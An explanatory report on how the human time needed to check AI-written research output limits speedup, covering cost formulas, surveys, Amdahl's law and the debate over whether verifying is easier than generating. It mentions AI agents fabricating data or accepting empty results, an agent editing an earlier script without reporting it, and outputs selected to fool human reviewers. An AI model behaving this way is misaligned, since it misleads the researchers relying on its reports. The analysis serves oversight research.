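# How the cost of checking limits what researchers gain from AI-written code, analyses and proofs

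## What checking research output involves

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do a good part of the daily work of research. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write the code that runs experiments, analyse the data and draft mathematical proofs. Many of them work as agents, which run programs, read the results and continue for many steps without a person. The researcher who uses the output is still responsible for it, and so has to decide whether it is good enough to rely on. That decision sometimes takes far longer than the AI system took to produce the output.

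The astronomer Rory Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, estimates that an agent can write thousands of lines of working code in minutes, and that a person may then need days or weeks to validate them. Gusev (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, describes swarms of coding agents with a standing instruction to make useful progress and not to stop. Within weeks, the swarms had produced notes, formal proofs and paper-length drafts in five areas across physical science and optimization theory. Gusev estimates that a full review would take months. Neither figure is a measurement, since Barnes speaks from experience and Gusev's review has yet to be done, but both suggest that checking the output takes longer than producing it.

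Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied ordinary use by analysing over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up about a third of their requests to clarify, check or revise the output. That figure excludes any checking done outside the chat. The team also questioned 251 of the scientists. 许 (2026), writing for a Chinese science newspaper in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, reported that about 45% of this group said time spent checking or correcting answers limited the value of AI to them.

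### Code, analyses and proofs

AI has taken over code more completely than other research output. Jan Leike, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude now produces almost all of the research code there, whereas people still wrote most of it by hand at the start of 2025. The simplest way to check such code is to run it and look at the output. More thorough checks include reading the code or writing unit tests, which are small programs that give one part of the code a known input and compare the result with the correct answer.

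Most researchers seem to go no further than running the code. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 accounts from a summer 2025 survey, each describing one task a researcher had given an AI tool and how they judged the result. Just over half (52.8%) mentioned running the code, 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. The true figures are probably higher, because O'Brien and colleagues counted a check only where the account named it and people may do more than they write down, but testing would have to be far more common than reported to be normal practice.

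To check a data analysis thoroughly, someone repeats it from the raw data, preferably without looking at the first attempt, and compares the results. A less thorough check is to look at what the tool did to the data, such as which rows it dropped and which test it ran, or to consider whether the result fits what else the researcher knows. Gu and colleagues, whose work O'Brien and colleagues discuss, watched 22 professional analysts check AI-generated analyses. The analysts began with the procedure and turned to the data once something looked wrong. An analysis can also become out of date after someone has checked it. In an example from Barnes, the eighth step of a project uses a file that the second step creates. After the researcher approves the eighth step's result, an agent edits the second step's script without reporting the change, so the approved result no longer reflects the current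 script.

Each step of a mathematical proof has to follow from what came before, and one bad step can invalidate the whole argument. A referee who samples one page in ten therefore learns little about whether the theorem holds. The traditional check is to read every line. The alternative is a proof assistant, a program such as Lean that checks each step mechanically, but a person or an AI system must first write the proof in the program's formal language.

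### The basic terms

*Checking cost* is the human time needed to decide whether an output is good enough to rely on. If an AI system fits a statistical model in one minute and the researcher spends forty minutes reading the script and comparing sample sizes with the original file, the checking cost is forty minutes. It doesn't include the time tests run unattended or the time needed to fix any problems found.

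A *silent error* is a mistake that causes no crash or warning and leaves a believable result. For example, if a survey file records missing ages as 999, an analysis script might average them in with the rest. Five missing ages among a thousand respondents would raise an average of 41 to almost 46, which is still a plausible average age. Other failures give no warning but are much easier to see. *PRBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can reproduce physics papers, describes a case in which the agent's scripts ran without an error and yielded zero output. A person would presumably have noticed, but the agents typically accepted such results as valid or even made up data. Silent errors are also much older than AI-written code. *scicode-lint* (2026) cites a count by Kapoor and Narayanan of 329 papers, across 17 fields, affected by data leakage, in which information from a model's test data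 slips into its training and makes the model look better than it is.

The *detection rate* of a check is the share of wrong outputs that it catches. Researchers rarely know this rate because they don't know how many errors they missed. They can estimate it by planting errors on purpose. For example, a programmer changes a "less than" sign to "greater than" and runs the tests to see whether any fail. If the programmer plants twenty such faults and the tests catch fifteen, the detection rate for faults of that kind is 75%. Software engineers call this mutation testing. Barnes, who prefers the term "falsification test", recommends it for AI-written code, arguing that a unit test confirms how code behaves but does not prove that wrong code would fail. However, some planted faults don't change the output, and the rate applies to real errors only to the extent that the planted ones resemble them.

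Researchers' sense of having checked output well is a poor guide to the checking they did. O'Brien and colleagues found no reliable link between people's confidence in their evaluation and the checks they reported making. Confidence was more closely associated with trust in the tool and in themselves.

*Ground truth* is a known right answer against which an output can be compared. To test an analysis script, a researcher can make up a data set containing an effect of known size and see whether the script recovers that size. For the real data, the right answer is usually unknown, since finding it is the purpose of the study. In a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike described how this makes it difficult to test whether an AI assistant helps people judge difficult work. The test needs tasks that come from the real world, that people cannot judge unaided, and that still have some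 ground truth, and tasks that meet all three conditions are hard to find.

The remaining terms sort tasks rather than errors. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, take over from Leike a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A *crisp task* has clear success criteria on which experts reliably agree, such as converting a column of temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius. A *fuzzy task* has no clear criteria, and competent experts may disagree about the result; deciding what a published paper implies for one's own project is an example. Where human judgement of a fuzzy task is also systematically flawed, Bowkis and colleagues speak of a *hard-to-supervise task*. (Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, draws a related line between work that people judge by watching a number go up, ordinary empirical science, and conceptual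 work that they can judge only by thinking about it.)

Whether a task is crisp or fuzzy does not determine how hard its output is to check. Recognising a bus in a photograph is a fuzzy task by Bowkis and colleagues' account, because nobody can say exactly what makes the answer right, but anyone can check it at a glance. A two-hundred-page proof is crisp and may take a referee a year to check. Real tasks also don't divide neatly into crisp and fuzzy. A reader commenting on Leike's essay points out that an AI system writing a new codebase makes dozens of fuzzy decisions along the way, such as what to plot and which patterns to flag as interesting. Bowkis and colleagues say much the same about tasks that only look crisp.

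### Wei's asymmetry of verification

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei observes that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. The standard example is sudoku. Solving one means trying many candidates against the constraints, while checking a finished grid means looking for a repeated digit in each row, column and box.

Checking can also take longer than producing the work. An essay full of factual claims may take longer to fact-check than it took to write, because the checker has to research claims that the writer could simply state. Wei gives the example of a diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes a few seconds to propose and would take years to test on a general population. Wei adds that many scientific hypotheses are also quicker to propose than to test.

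Other tasks fall in between, with checking an answer taking about as much effort as producing one. Wei's examples are adding two 900-digit numbers and writing some data-processing programs, where following someone else's code takes as long as writing one's own. The data-processing example matters more for research than the sudoku does, because much of what scientists ask AI tools to do is data processing.

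Wei points out that preparation can make checking easier. Anyone with an answer key can mark a competition mathematics problem, and a programmer with good test cases can check a solution without having to read it. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. If the task is to name a Dutch soccer player, a list of famous ones speeds up the check but won't settle every answer. Preparation also takes time, so it is most worthwhile when many outputs will go through the same check. An answer key requires that somebody already has the answer, so checking new research calls for indirect preparation, such as the invented data set with a known effect in it.

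Wei goes on to propose a "verifier's law": the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. Training works by trying many solutions and rewarding the good ones, so it needs a check that can run over and over. Wei names five properties that help:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- a check takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the verdict tracks real quality closely;
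- the check can rank solutions, and does more than pass or fail them.

As evidence, Wei observes that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that AI has solved most of these benchmarks. This evidence is weaker than it looks because researchers choose benchmarks partly for being easy to score, as Wei more or less concedes, so there is no comparable record for tasks that are hard to score.

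The law is also about checks that a machine makes during training, whereas this report is about the time a person spends checking a particular output afterwards. The two are related because, if Wei is right, AI systems will tend to be strongest at tasks with fast automatic checks, which are often tasks where a researcher can check the output quickly too. Where no such check exists, the output is more likely to be wrong and errors take longer to find.

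### Three questions a check can answer

People often confuse three questions about research output: whether it is correct, whether it answers the researcher's question, and whether the researcher understands it. Suppose a researcher asks an AI system whether a new teaching method raises exam scores. The system compares pupils who finished a course taught the new way with pupils taught the old way, and every calculation is right. But if weaker pupils dropped out of the new course, the comparison is poor evidence of the method's effect. The researcher may also not know why the system's script left out twelve schools, even if there was a good reason.

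Tests and proof assistants check whether output is correct against a statement of what it should be, and that statement can be wrong. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) reports that an agent asked to implement a model from a published description tended to reproduce the description's mistakes. Comparing the code with the description would not reveal those mistakes, because the two agree. Finding them requires a reviewer who can reason beyond the document. For a similar reason, Barnes separates verifying code from interpreting results, a harder job that researchers cannot yet hand over to AI entirely.

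Understanding code takes work beyond testing it, since a program can pass every test even when its owner cannot explain it. O'Brien and colleagues cite an argument by Storey that such code builds up a kind of debt, which falls due when somebody has to change or defend it. How much this matters depends on the use. It probably doesn't matter much for a script that draws one figure. But a researcher who cannot explain the code for a paper's central method is badly placed to answer for the result, so the hours needed to understand that code should count toward the cost of checking.

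### The claim and its rivals

The claim examined here is that AI help speeds research up only where checking the output takes the researcher much less work than producing it by hand would have. How quickly the AI system produced the output doesn't affect this comparison. The mathematician Terence Tao holds something close to this view, according to OpenAI's summary. He thinks that AI now saves more time than it wastes in mathematics and theoretical physics, and that the bottleneck is moving towards choosing good problems, designing sound workflows and checking results carefully.

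One of three views that compete with this claim is that checking work is nearly always easier than producing it, so the condition in the claim rarely fails and sets no real limit.

Another view is that machines can do the checking, so that it takes little human time. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, points to mathematicians who check AI-written proofs with Lean and programmers who check AI-written code with unit tests, and predicts that the practice will spread to all other knowledge work.

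The last rival view is that most output needs little checking, or that other limits come first. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists and found some support for this view. The scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, but they also reported spending substantial time verifying AI output. A laboratory that can test ten compounds a month, for example, gains little from a hundred more suggestions, however quickly its staff can check the reasoning behind them.

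## The view that checking cost limits the speedup

A researcher who gives a task to an AI system still has to instruct it, check its output and redo whatever is wrong. If these steps together take as long as doing the task by hand, the researcher has saved no time.

### A formula for the speedup

Five quantities are enough to work out the gain:

- *h*, the hours the task takes by hand, including any checks the researcher would make on their own work;
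- *d*, the hours it takes to instruct the AI system;
- *c*, the hours it takes to check the output;
- *p*, the chance that the output is right;
- *s*, the detection rate of the check.

The output is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and the check catches a share *s* of those cases. Suppose that the researcher redoes each of them by hand, which takes *h* hours. The expected time with AI is then

*T* = *d* + *c* + (1 − *p*) × *s* × *h*

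and the speedup is *h*/*T*.

Suppose a task takes ten hours by hand and half an hour to explain to an AI system. The system gets it right 80% of the time, and the check catches every error. Redoing the other 20% by hand adds two hours on average, so *T* is 2.5 hours plus the time spent checking. With one hour of checking, the total is 3.5 hours and the speedup is 2.9×. With five hours of checking, the speedup is only 1.3×. With 7.5 hours, the total is ten hours, the same as doing the task by hand.

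A more accurate AI system reduces the redoing term but not the other two. Even if the output were always right, a researcher who didn't know that would still check it, so the speedup could not exceed *h*/(*d* + *c*). In the example, this ceiling is 6.7× with one hour of checking and 1.8× with five. Lijo (2026) proves a version of this limit in *Counting the Bandages* that also counts time spent waiting for the output and holds for any error rate and any kind of check.

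With the 80% system, a researcher who wants to work twice as fast can spend up to 2.5 hours on checking, a quarter of the time the task takes by hand. Working three times as fast leaves only 50 minutes. A fivefold gain is impossible even if checking takes no time, because instructing the system and redoing failed work already take 2.5 hours. A gain of 1.25× leaves 5.5 hours for checking, more than half the time the task takes by hand. The claim that checking must be much faster than production therefore holds for large gains, but small gains need it to be only somewhat faster.

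The assumption that researchers redo the work from scratch whenever they catch an error is pessimistic, since many errors take minutes to fix. If a repair took one hour instead of ten, the speedup with an hour of checking would rise from 2.9× to 5.9×, but the ceiling would still be 6.7×.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applies nearly the same formula to 220 real work tasks from 44 occupations. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task by hand and 109 minutes to review a finished one. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, worked 90 times as fast as the experts, and graders preferred its work to the expert's 39% of the time. If an expert reviews one attempt and redoes the task whenever the attempt isn't better than their own work would be, the speedup falls from 90× to 1.12×. For the older GPT-4o, whose work graders preferred 12.5% of the time, the same procedure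 gives 0.87×, which is slower than working without AI.

The figure for GPT-5 is probably too low. Other experts who looked at the losing outputs most often judged them acceptable but weaker than the human version, so many would not have needed redoing. The review time also comes from graders who were comparing several pieces of work, which may take longer than deciding whether one is usable. Lijo recalculated the speedup with repairs taking anywhere from no time to as long as a full redo, and got a range from 1.12× to 3.56×. The top of that range doesn't depend on how good the model is. Models newer than GPT-5 would move the result up within the range, but even instant output would raise the top only to 3.7× unless review became quicker.

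The speedup depends on how long checking takes compared with doing the work by hand. Even with the days of validation that Barnes describes, the scientist saves time if writing the code would have taken months. Comparing checking time with the time the AI system took can mislead. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) defines a "Verification Tax" on AI-written code, which is the cost of tests, review, security checks and rework divided by the cost of generating the code. It suggests that studies of AI coding disagree partly because they observed different values of this ratio. But the tax rises when generation gets cheaper, even if checking takes no longer. If the cost of generating some code falls from $2 to $1 while review and rework stay at $100, the tax doubles.

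### Errors that the check misses

Few checks catch every error. Suppose a check catches 70% of wrong outputs and the AI system is still right 80% of the time. Of 100 outputs, 20 are wrong, and the check catches 14 of them. The researcher accepts the other 86, of which 6 (about 7%) are wrong.

These errors add up when a result rests on several outputs. If a paper uses ten accepted outputs and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is (80/86)¹⁰, or 49%. If the errors are not independent, for instance because several scripts call the same faulty function, that chance is higher, but when errors do occur, they come several at a time.

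*T* doesn't include any of this damage. A lower detection rate makes the work look faster, because the researcher redoes less of it. If checking takes an hour, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% raises the speedup from 2.9× to 3.4×.

Lijo illustrates the problem with two analysts who use the same AI system to draft a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes. Measured by time alone, the careful analyst has a speedup of 2.6× and the careless one 15×. Lijo thinks the careless analyst has only postponed the other 28 minutes of work, and that whoever finds the wrong figures will have to spend even longer dealing with them.

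In a small experiment on this effect, Lijo had an AI model review 40 such drafts, 30% of which contained a planted wrong figure. When told the true error rate, the reviewer caught every planted error. When told the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up for 29 of the 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. The result shows how misplaced trust can make work both faster and worse, though the experiment tested only one AI model, with its costs written into its instructions, and people may behave differently.

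Checking time and detection rate also depend on each other. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, use a cost formula much like the one above, but let the detection rate rise with the effort spent on checking, with each extra bit of effort catching less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that every hour of checking catches half of the errors still left. The ten-hour task then offers these choices:

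| Hours of checking | Errors caught | Speedup | Accepted outputs that are wrong | Chance that ten accepted outputs include an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4.0× | 11% | 69% |
| 2 | 75% | 2.5× | 6% | 45% |
| 3 | 88% | 1.9× | 3% | 26% |
| 4 | 94% | 1.6× | 1.5% | 14% |

The same researcher using the same AI system could truthfully report a speedup of 4× or 1.6×, so a speedup means little without its error rate. The strongest form of the claim is about how long it takes to reach a fixed level of reliability. A researcher who wants ten sound outputs for the main result of a paper is near the bottom of the table, however promising the first hour of checking seemed.

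### Projects in which AI helps with only part of the work

So far the formula covers a single task. For a whole project, the relevant rule is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl devised in 1967 to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. If a share *f* of the project becomes *k* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the speedup of the whole is

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

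*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, assumes for illustration that writing the design takes 20% of a project's time. If AI makes that stage 20 times as fast, the whole project becomes 1.235 times as fast. If the stage took no time, the project would be 1.25 times as fast.

The limits on the task and on the project compound. If tasks like the ten-hour example make up half of a project, a 2.9× gain on each one speeds up the project by only 1.5×. If each task needs five hours of checking, the project's speedup falls to 1.14×, which a researcher might not notice.

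The result depends heavily on *f*, which people often guess. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies the law to a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. Liang assumes that about 90% of scientific labour is routine, which caps the speedup at 10×, and finds that this matches the forecast, though it matches only the ten-year end. Five years would be a 20× speedup, which would require at least 95% of the labour to be routine. Nobody has measured the routine share well enough to tell 90% from 95%.

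Amdahl's law also assumes that the rest of the project stays fixed. *Between Spark and Silicon* acknowledges that AI may help with specification and debugging too, which would make *f* larger. Researchers can also check one output while the system produces the next, so the project may finish sooner even if the total work is unchanged. Some researchers will use the time they save to do more. Someone who runs forty variations of an analysis instead of four may finish no earlier but still have better evidence, provided they can check all forty.

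### Liang's novelty bottleneck

What happens to the speedup as tasks get bigger? In the formula, instructing the system took a fixed half hour, but a larger task usually needs more instruction and more checking. Liang models this by treating a task as a series of *E* small decisions. A person working with an AI agent has to specify what they want, check the output, correct mistakes and break the task into pieces the agent can handle. Each of these takes a constant amount of effort per decision, so total human effort is

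*H* = (*ν* + *c*ᵥ + *c*꜀ + *c*_d) × *E*

The first coefficient, *ν*, is novelty, the share of decisions that the person has to make because the agent cannot work them out from what it already knows. The other three are the effort per decision spent on checking, correcting and breaking up the task.

Liang concludes that human effort stays proportional to the size of the task unless all four coefficients are zero. A better agent lowers the coefficients, but doubling the size of the task still doubles the effort. Effort cannot grow at an intermediate rate, such as with the square root of the task's size.

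Liang acknowledges that the proportionality is "assumed into the model". The lack of a middle ground follows directly from that assumption, because a constant multiplied by *E* is either zero or proportional to *E*, though Liang presents it as a result that is not obvious. Liang's simulations don't add support either. Effort in them grows almost exactly in proportion to task size, but this was inevitable because each simulated decision adds the same average cost.

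The speedup can also be very large when effort is proportional to the size of the task, because work by hand grows with the size of the task too. If a decision takes one unit of effort by hand and the four coefficients add up to 0.1, the person works ten times as fast on a task of any size. Liang makes the same point about a tenfold gain. Under the model, however, the speedup can't keep growing as tasks get longer.

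Even that depends on the model's assumptions. One is that the decisions are roughly independent. But a single instruction, such as "apply the same exclusion rules in every analysis", can settle hundreds of later decisions. Liang accepts this but expects the saving to be limited. Another assumption is that the agent learns nothing during the task. If it did learn from each correction, the person would have to specify less and less as the work went on, and their effort could grow far more slowly than the task. Liang considers this the most likely way for the model to fail.

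This view depends most on the assumption that a person has to inspect some fixed share of the output. Liang allows that tests and formal proofs can remove this need, and random sampling can too. Suppose an AI system labels a million survey answers, and a researcher checks 300 of them at random and finds no mistakes. The researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong, and a sample of 300 would give the same confidence for ten million labels. So where a low error rate is good enough, which it isn't for proofs, checking effort need not grow with the size of the task.

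Liang also argues from the way errors build up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a hundred steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. To keep the chance of an error-free run between checks at 80% or more, a person has to check the work every 22 steps. Liang is right that the number of checks grows with the length of the task if the agent's reliability is fixed. But as agents improve, checks become rarer much faster than the logarithmic rate Liang gives. By the formula in the same passage, an agent with 99.9% reliability needs a check only every 223 steps, so a thousand-step task needs about four checks instead of 45.

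One part of the model survives these objections, and it is a reason not to blame checking alone. Even if checks took no effort and were always right, the person would still have to make the novel decisions, because knowing whether an answer is right is different from knowing what one wants. This hardly matters for a routine file conversion, but in a research project whose aim changes with each result, giving instructions could take more of the researcher's time than checking does.

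### The cost curves of Catalini, Hui and Wu

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, move from the single worker to the whole economy. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that can work across most kinds of task.) They give every task two costs. The cost to automate is the difficulty of the task divided by the available computing power, which in the simplest version of the model also stands for accumulated knowledge. The cost to verify is

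wage × feedback delay / experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether something worked, which is milliseconds for a compilation error and years for an investment in a start-up. Experience makes checking easier because an expert can often tell how something will turn out without waiting.

AI takes over a task when automating it costs less than a person's wage. People can verify the result when doing so costs less than a set budget, which reflects how much a mistake would matter to whoever is paying. These two conditions divide all tasks into four zones:

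| | Verifying fits the budget | Verifying exceeds the budget |
|---|---|---|
| **AI costs less than a person** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **AI costs more than a person** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Converting a data file would probably fall in the Safe Industrial Zone, because an AI system can do it for pennies and a few comparisons with the original reveal most errors. A twenty-year forecast of a drug's side effects belongs in the Runaway Risk Zone, because an AI system can write one in a minute but nobody can confirm it for decades.

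As computing power grows, tasks move from the lower row to the upper one. Nothing in the model moves them from right to left by itself, and one process moves them from left to right. People gain the experience they need for checking by doing routine work, which AI takes over first. If the amount of routine work halves and no other training replaces it, experience eventually halves too, and the cost to verify doubles. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop".

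They expect firms to drift towards using AI without checking its work. A firm with a task in the Runaway Risk Zone can leave it to people or let AI do it unverified. If the firm gets the savings and others bear most of the cost of failures, the second choice is more profitable, and competition pushes other firms to do the same. They propose liability rules to raise the budget for verification, simulated practice to rebuild experience, and better monitoring to shorten the feedback delay.

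Much of this follows from how the authors set up the model. The gap between what AI can do and what people can verify widens because computing power lowers the cost of doing the work but is not a factor in the cost of checking it. The authors consider AI checkers, but expect them to share the mistakes of the systems they check. This is an empirical claim that they assume in the model and do not test.

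Once a check becomes measurable, as when a programmer turns it into a unit test, Catalini and colleagues count it as execution rather than verification. This defines verification as whatever machines cannot yet measure, so its continued scarcity is unsurprising. They also count unverified AI work as adding nothing to valid output, although four out of five unchecked outputs in the ten-hour example would be right. Such outputs have some value, even if a researcher may have good reason not to rely on them.

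The cost to verify is also broader than checking cost as defined earlier, because it includes the wait for the truth to emerge and the risk carried meanwhile. An expert might read the twenty-year forecast in an afternoon, but reading can't settle whether it is right. The wait to find out would be just as long for a forecast written by hand, so it limits what anyone can know but doesn't by itself reduce the speedup from AI.

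The effect of lost experience on the cost of checking depends on wages. Catalini and colleagues hold the wage fixed in their core model, but in an extension they let expert wages rise faster than experience, so a more experienced checker is quicker but costs more per task. A loss of experience would then make checking cheaper, unless the shortage of experts raised wages enough to cancel the effect.

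The predicted drift toward unchecked use has a firmer basis, because it follows from who is harmed by failures. The drift should be weaker among researchers who are answerable for their results, since a retraction hurts the person who skipped the check, but it would not disappear, because other scientists who build on a wrong result also lose time.

*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) makes a related argument about science as a whole. A better generator lets one person produce many more plausible papers, whereas a better checker still has to go through each paper separately, and checking a complex claim is harder to split among many workers or machines. Even with very good AI checkers, the work of generating papers and the work of checking them would therefore grow at different rates. This is a serious problem for journals,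 which cannot control how many papers they receive, but researchers who use AI for their own work can ask for less output. If an agent produces a hundred analyses and the researcher checks and uses only five, the other ninety-five take almost no effort, and the speedup on the five is unchanged.

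## The view that checking is easier than producing

The formula implies that AI help gives a large speedup only when checking takes a small fraction of the time the task takes by hand. Some researchers think checking is normally that quick, in research as in other fields. The best-known defenders of this view, Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, worked together on early methods for training AI systems from human judgements of their behaviour. Both see the ease of checking as a reason to expect that people can hand much of alignment research to AI.

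### Problems that are slow to solve and quick to check

The idea has a precise form in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work it takes to solve problems. Suppose a school wants to fit 200 exams into ten time slots so that no pupil has two exams at once. Finding such a timetable may take an enormous search, but checking one only means looking for clashes.

Theorists count a method as quick if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" has evidence, such as the timetable, that a computer can check quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do differ, some problems with quick checks have no quick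 solution.

*Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. The RSA encryption system relies on this difference, and its inventors' company published a series of such products as a challenge. In February 2020, Fabrice Boudot, Paul Zimmermann and four colleagues factored one with 250 digits, a computation that would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years.

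Anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying the two factors, which takes almost no effort. They don't need to read the team's code, because a bug could have wasted computing time but could not have made two wrong factors multiply to the right number.

### Leike's argument about research

*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) argues that evaluation is easier than generation well beyond formal problems. Football fans can tell which team is playing better without being able to play at that level, and people choose sensibly between smartphones they could never build. Employers spend much less time judging an employee's work than the employee spends doing it. Leike argues that if such judgements carried no information, promotions and firings would be close to random and companies would gain nothing from them.

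Leike's evidence for research comes from an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in which two committees judged the same papers. Leike estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that four reviews take three hours each, or 12 in total. Yet the committees reached the same decision on 77% of papers.

If each committee accepts about a quarter of the papers, as is usual, two committees that decided at random would still agree 62.5% of the time, so 77% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. At that level, each committee would reject 46% of the papers that the other accepted. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, since two committees that never look at the code can both accept a paper whose code is wrong. Leike claims only that the principle holds for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, and leaves open whether such papers advance knowledge.

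In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike described the goal as automating 99% or even 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research, so that researchers would get 100 or 1,000 times as much done. For a hundredfold gain, everything that people still do, including checking, has to fit into 1% of the original effort. Twelve hours of review for 1,000 hours of writing is 1.2%, which is only slightly over that limit, but it provides only the reliability of conference review. Leike said that people could not look through all the work of such a system in detail and would miss important bugs, so the plan includes AI assistance for the human evaluators.

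Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the problem could not convince anybody else, and every AI developer would have to find the solution independently. That would be strange, since researchers persuade each other all the time. But they do so partly through trust, so a result can spread through a field even if most of the people who accept it never checked it. Carlsmith points out that people often have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to do good research, and that such evidence is harder to get for an AI system.

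Leike also lists exceptions to the principle. It is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog, but very hard to tell whether a given file is an encrypted picture of a dog. A case closer to research is code that nobody can safely run before reviewing it, because it might contain something harmful. Leike thinks rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw someone has hidden in it.

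### Christiano's version

Christiano stated the view more strongly in 2022, in a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubts that people could verify alignment research done by AI. In Christiano's experience, checking work is far easier than producing it in nearly every field of research and development. A physicist can confirm that general relativity explains the observations without being able to invent it, and testing a quantum computer is much easier than building one. Christiano thinks that even philosophy and ideas about alignment are easier to evaluate than to come up with, but admits that other people's intuitions differ and that it is unclear how to settle the matter.

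Christiano also lists software as easier to check than to produce, provided the checker can use the program and gets good tests and a clear explanation of what the programmer did and why. The producer has then already done part of the checker's work. A researcher can easily ask an AI system for explanations and tests, but then has to decide how far to trust them.

### Wentworth's objection about selection

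John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that complexity theory gives this intuition much less support than people suppose. Theorists define NP to include only problems whose solutions are quick to check, so he concludes that NP supports the intuition only for problems of that kind.

Some of Leike's everyday examples have the same weakness. Leike says that any sport worth watching is easy to judge, but a sport that was hard to follow would never have attracted spectators. Products that buyers can't easily judge are often bad. Leike's own example is nutritional supplements, which often lack the promised benefits or contain less of the active ingredient than the label states, because testing them requires laboratory equipment.

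Wentworth also gives an example where checking is harder than producing. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Several readers objected that this compares writing one program of your own choice with judging every program somebody else might choose. They have a point, since a one-line program that prints a word is as easy to check as to write.

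One reader suggested a better example, the RSA problem with the roles reversed. You can instantly produce a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two large primes. Someone who receives only the number knows no practical way to verify that property except by factoring it. If you also send the two primes, the recipient can verify it quickly by multiplying them and testing that both are prime. How hard an answer is to check therefore depends on what evidence comes with it.

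The first person to reply to Wentworth concluded from cases like this that you should send back whatever you can't check. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and get one that is barely taller, you can ask for a taller pile instead of buying a better ruler. A researcher can likewise reject a clever 400-line script and ask for a plainer one. Wentworth answered that this fails when the producer looks for outputs that will fool the checker, because those outputs don't look doubtful, so nobody sends them back.

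This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. In a discussion of Leike's plan, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one commenter argues that selecting research that looks promising to human reviewers also selects research that fools them. Suppose an AI agent makes 1,000 attempts at a hard problem and 5% of them are right. A check that passes every right answer and catches 70% of the wrong ones will pass 50 right answers and 285 wrong ones, so 85% of the answers that pass are wrong. When the system was right 80% of the time, only 7% of the answers that passed the same check were wrong. Someone factoring an RSA number doesn't have this problem, however many bad guesses they make, because multiplying the factors exposes every wrong answer.

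### Flaws that nobody points out

Wentworth raised a different objection in comments on Carlsmith's essay. If an AI system reports that a paper lacks a particular key idea, a researcher can usually confirm that the idea is missing, but a report that the paper looks good gives the researcher nothing to confirm.

Wentworth gives the example of trying to find out how long cells take to reabsorb neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. Two experiments gave conflicting figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating the experiments would probably give the same figures. Wentworth thinks one figure rests on an unstated assumption, apparently that cells have reabsorbed the chemical once it has cleared the gap between them. An experiment can test that assumption, but only after somebody has noticed it.

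One example is enough to prove that a paper contains a flaw. Proving that it contains none is harder, because it requires ruling out a flaw in every step and every assumption, including unstated assumptions.

The exam timetable has the same structure. Someone can prove that a timetable without clashes exists by showing it to you, but proving that none exists takes a different kind of evidence. Sometimes a short argument is enough. For example, eleven exams can't fit into ten slots if every two of them share a pupil. But most complexity theorists believe that for many problems in NP, a "no" does not always have evidence that is quick to check. The theory that supports the optimists therefore also contains a formal version of Wentworth's objection.

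The history of the four colour theorem shows how much easier checking can be than producing. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood produced a map on which Kempe's method fails. Finding the map was slow, but following Kempe's steps on it is enough to confirm the flaw.

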